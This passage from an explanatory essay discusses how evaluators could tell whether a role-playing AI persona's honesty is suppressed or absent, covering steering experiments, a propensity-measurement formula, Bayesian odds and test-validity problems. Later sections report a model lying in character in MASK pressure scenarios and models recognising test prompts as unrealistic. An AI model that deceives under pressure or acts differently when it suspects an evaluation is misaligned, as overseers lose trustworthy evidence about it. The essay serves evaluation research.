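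Zare hasn't run the test. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest experiment, in which models were steered towards irrelevant topics throughout their replies. In one example, the open model Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered towards body positions. It wrote about standing and sitting, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and went back to probability. It recovered like this in 3.8% of its steered replies, and never restarted an answer without steering.

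The model might have corrected itself because it was resisting the steering, or only because it reread its own off-topic text. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to an unsteered copy. It corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model, so noticing the mistake seems to depend largely on rereading. But rereading explained only about half of how well the model stayed on topic afterwards. Text after a genuine correction improved about twice as much as text after an on-topic opening of the same length.

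A test of values would need the same controls. It would also have to take place within one conversation, or in an agent that keeps notes, because a new conversation starts from the same weights. The test can show how a value returns after a known obstacle is removed, which would give the evaluator something to compare Robin with. It can't show whether Robin's honesty is blocked, because it relies on the researchers knowing that their own intervention didn't change the weights.

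### Too much of a tendency

A pass rate treats all failures alike, but a model can fail by correcting people too little or too much. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues devised a statistical model for this. The usual models of exam results assume that more ability never hurts. For a *propensity*, meaning a systematic tendency to behave in some way, they assume that each question has a range and that success is likely only if the tendency lies within it:

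*P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))*

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and l and u are the lower and upper ends of the range. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1, and a sets how steeply. A is a scaling factor that makes success certain in the middle of the range. The curve is also made steeper when the range is narrow. If there is no upper limit, the last term is always 1 and the formula becomes an ordinary ability curve.

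For example, let θ be readiness to correct people, on a scale from −3 to 3. A distressed customer has misunderstood his policy and needs a gentle correction, so the range is −1 to 1. With a basic slope of 1, the formula gives a success rate of 100% at 0, about 57% at either end of the range, and 7% at −2 or 2. The model at −2 says nothing and the model at 2 lectures him, but they pass equally often. If another customer is obviously joking, the range might be −3 to 0. The model at −2 now succeeds 95% of the time and the model at 2 succeeds 2%. With enough questions like these, a developer can estimate a model's θ and see whether it corrects people too little or too much.

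The approach also clarifies what counts as a good control, because Romero-Alvarado and colleagues distinguish tasks that call for a neutral tendency from tasks that the tendency doesn't affect. A joke about flood cover is a useful control because a model that is too ready to correct people will fail it, while a multiplication problem is useless because that readiness doesn't affect the answer.

Researchers tested twelve models on four tendencies, such as risk aversion, using system prompts that each called for one of seven levels of a tendency. For most models, the estimated tendency followed the prompt closely. The researchers also trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right, based on 18 kinds of capability the questions demanded. Adding information about the tendencies improved the predictions modestly. The program's accuracy score, on a scale where 0.5 is chance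 and 1 is perfect, rose by 0.019 on benchmarks it hadn't seen and hardly changed on those it had.

Because prompts move θ so easily, an estimate made while the model is playing Robin describes the model as Robin, and either a blocked value or a missing one could produce a low θ. A poor fit between θ and the model's answers might be more revealing. If a model's θ lies well inside the range for a group of questions and the model still fails them, the cause must be something other than the general strength of the tendency, possibly a mask.

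Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, have since released questions for 28 tendencies, each in ten contexts such as financial advice and cybersecurity. Honesty isn't among them, and the closest is *ultracrepidarianism*, giving opinions on things one doesn't know about. Every question's intended range extends to one end of the scale, so no single question can detect both too much and too little of a tendency. The ranges are also somewhat uncertain. A language model that judged them independently matched both ends exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

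### Putting numbers on Robin

Before testing, suppose the evaluator thinks it equally likely that Robin's value is blocked or missing, so the odds are 1 to 1. She removes the role, and the corrections return. She judges that this had a probability of 0.9 if the value was blocked. If it was missing, she puts the probability at 0.2, because a model might correct people for some other reason, such as imitating a reference book. She then runs the relearning test, and the model learns quickly. She gives this a probability of 0.7 if the value was blocked and 0.35 if it was missing. If the tests are independent, she can multiply the ratios:

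*odds = 1 × (0.9 / 0.2) × (0.7 / 0.35) = 1 × 4.5 × 2 = 9*

The odds are now 9 to 1 that the value is blocked, which is a probability of 90%.

The tests may not be independent, though. If the value is missing and the model corrects people only because it is imitating a reference book, it will probably relearn quickly for the same reason. Suppose that once such a model has passed the removal test, its probability of fast relearning is 0.7 rather than 0.35. Fast relearning is then equally likely whether the value is blocked or missing, so the odds that it is blocked stay at 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82%.

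Ideally, these probabilities would come from experiments. Researchers could build twenty models with a known obstacle blocking the value and twenty that never had the value, then count how many in each group pass. But they would have to be sure the models had turned out as intended. Smith and colleagues caution that the beliefs and goals of a specially fine-tuned model can be as hard to establish as those of any other model.

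### The rival with a built-in exception

The calculation left out the other explanation of the swindler case, that training taught the model to correct people except when it is playing a role. The value would then be missing in role-play, but corrections would still be expected to return without Robin. The probability of that result is 0.9 under either hypothesis, so the removal test can't distinguish between them.

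Relearning doesn't help much either. A model that already corrects people outside its roles only has to extend the habit to them, so the probability of fast relearning might be 0.6. The table gives all three hypotheses equal starting probabilities and treats the tests as independent.

| Hypothesis | Corrections return without Robin | Fast relearning | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
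| Blocked by the role | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 51% |
| Built-in exception for roles | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 44% |
| Missing everywhere | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 6% |

(The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.) The same two results that seemed to make a blocked value 90% likely now make it about 50% likely.

To do better, the evaluator needs evidence from the model while it is playing Robin. She could weaken the instruction-following direction that Han and colleagues found while leaving Robin's description in the prompt. If the model drops the character, she has only removed the role by another method. But if it stays as cheerful as before and starts correcting customers in Robin's voice, its honesty probably extended to the role and the instruction was suppressing it. If that result has a probability of 0.6 for a blocked value and 0.2 for an exception, it triples the odds of a blocked value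 over an exception, from 7:6 to 3.5:1.

She could also vary the length and force of the role description. A mask can work by degrees, so a long, forceful description of Robin should suppress more corrections than a single line. An exception for roles would more naturally apply in full as soon as the model treats the prompt as assigning one. This evidence is weaker, because a model may treat a single line as an instruction about tone rather than a role.

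The training record could be evidence for an exception if it contains thousands of scenes in which a character leaves a false claim uncorrected and the trainers rewarded the reply, because the model would have had ample opportunity to learn one. The internal test could also be evidence for one if the model registered the error and the customer's sincerity but never began to form a correction.

### Tests that create what they look for

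Any test that brings corrections back intervenes on the model, and the intervention itself may produce the corrections. McKenzie and colleagues added a sentence telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic. The share of replies in which it started again rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. The sentence might simply have made phrases such as "wait" more likely, so they do not conclude that it activated a dormant ability to self-monitor.

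They also trained a smaller model on invented examples of self-correction. The model restarted its attempts more often, but its second attempts were no more successful than before. A model could similarly learn to say "Actually, your policy doesn't cover that" without checking the policy any more closely.

One safeguard is to use the same method to try to produce the opposite result. If one sentence gets the model to correct every error and a similar sentence gets it to confirm every error, the results show that it follows instructions. Another safeguard is to run the test on a model that never had the value.

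The evaluator can also copy the weights and run each test on a fresh copy, so nothing the model learns in the relearning test affects the other tests, whereas a psychologist can't give the same baby two different upbringings. The evaluator can rely more on tests that only remove something from the model, since they have fewer ways to add a value that wasn't there.

### When the model takes the scenario for fiction

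Most of these tests use invented customers, and the model may treat them as fictional. If so, its honesty may be intact but not triggered, as when a model mistakes a sincere question about a share for part of a story.

Smith and colleagues give reasons to take this seriously. They looked at MASK, a set of scenarios that tests whether models lie under pressure. In one scenario, the model is a secret service agent, and the President asks him about a security breach that he would rather hide. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it did so in the style of a novel, describing the agent's ramrod posture and the adrenaline in his veins. When they asked Google's models whether prompts like these were likely to turn up in real use, all but the smallest found most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the writer of such a prompt probably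 had, it often guessed AI safety researcher. These models date from 2025, but the larger and newer ones were generally the more sceptical, so the problem has probably not gone away. (A model may not consider how realistic a scenario is until somebody asks.)

They also tried a simple version of the removal test by telling Gemini, after the MASK scenarios, that it could stop role-playing and then asking it about itself. It almost always dropped the character and identified itself as Gemini. For Robin, an evaluator might read such a result as the end of a block, but one would expect the same result if the model had known all along that it was playing a part.

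A different prompt gave the opposite result. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to get it to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They think the plain statement changed what the model believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. The same could happen with Robin. If the role's description says that the company's policies cover "all water damage", a model that doesn't correct a false statement about floods may believe it. The evaluator therefore needs to know what the model believes *while* it is playing Robin. Asking it wouldn't settle this, because a model that is keeping up a lie would give the same answer as one that believes it.

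She can at least vary how realistic the test is. She could replay, word for word, real conversations in which Robin let an error pass, and compare them with versions that read more and more like fiction. If the model corrects customers in the realistic versions but stops as the fiction becomes more obvious, it was probably playing along with the story. If it also lets errors pass in the real conversations, fiction is a poor explanation, and she still doesn't know whether the model's honesty is blocked or missing.
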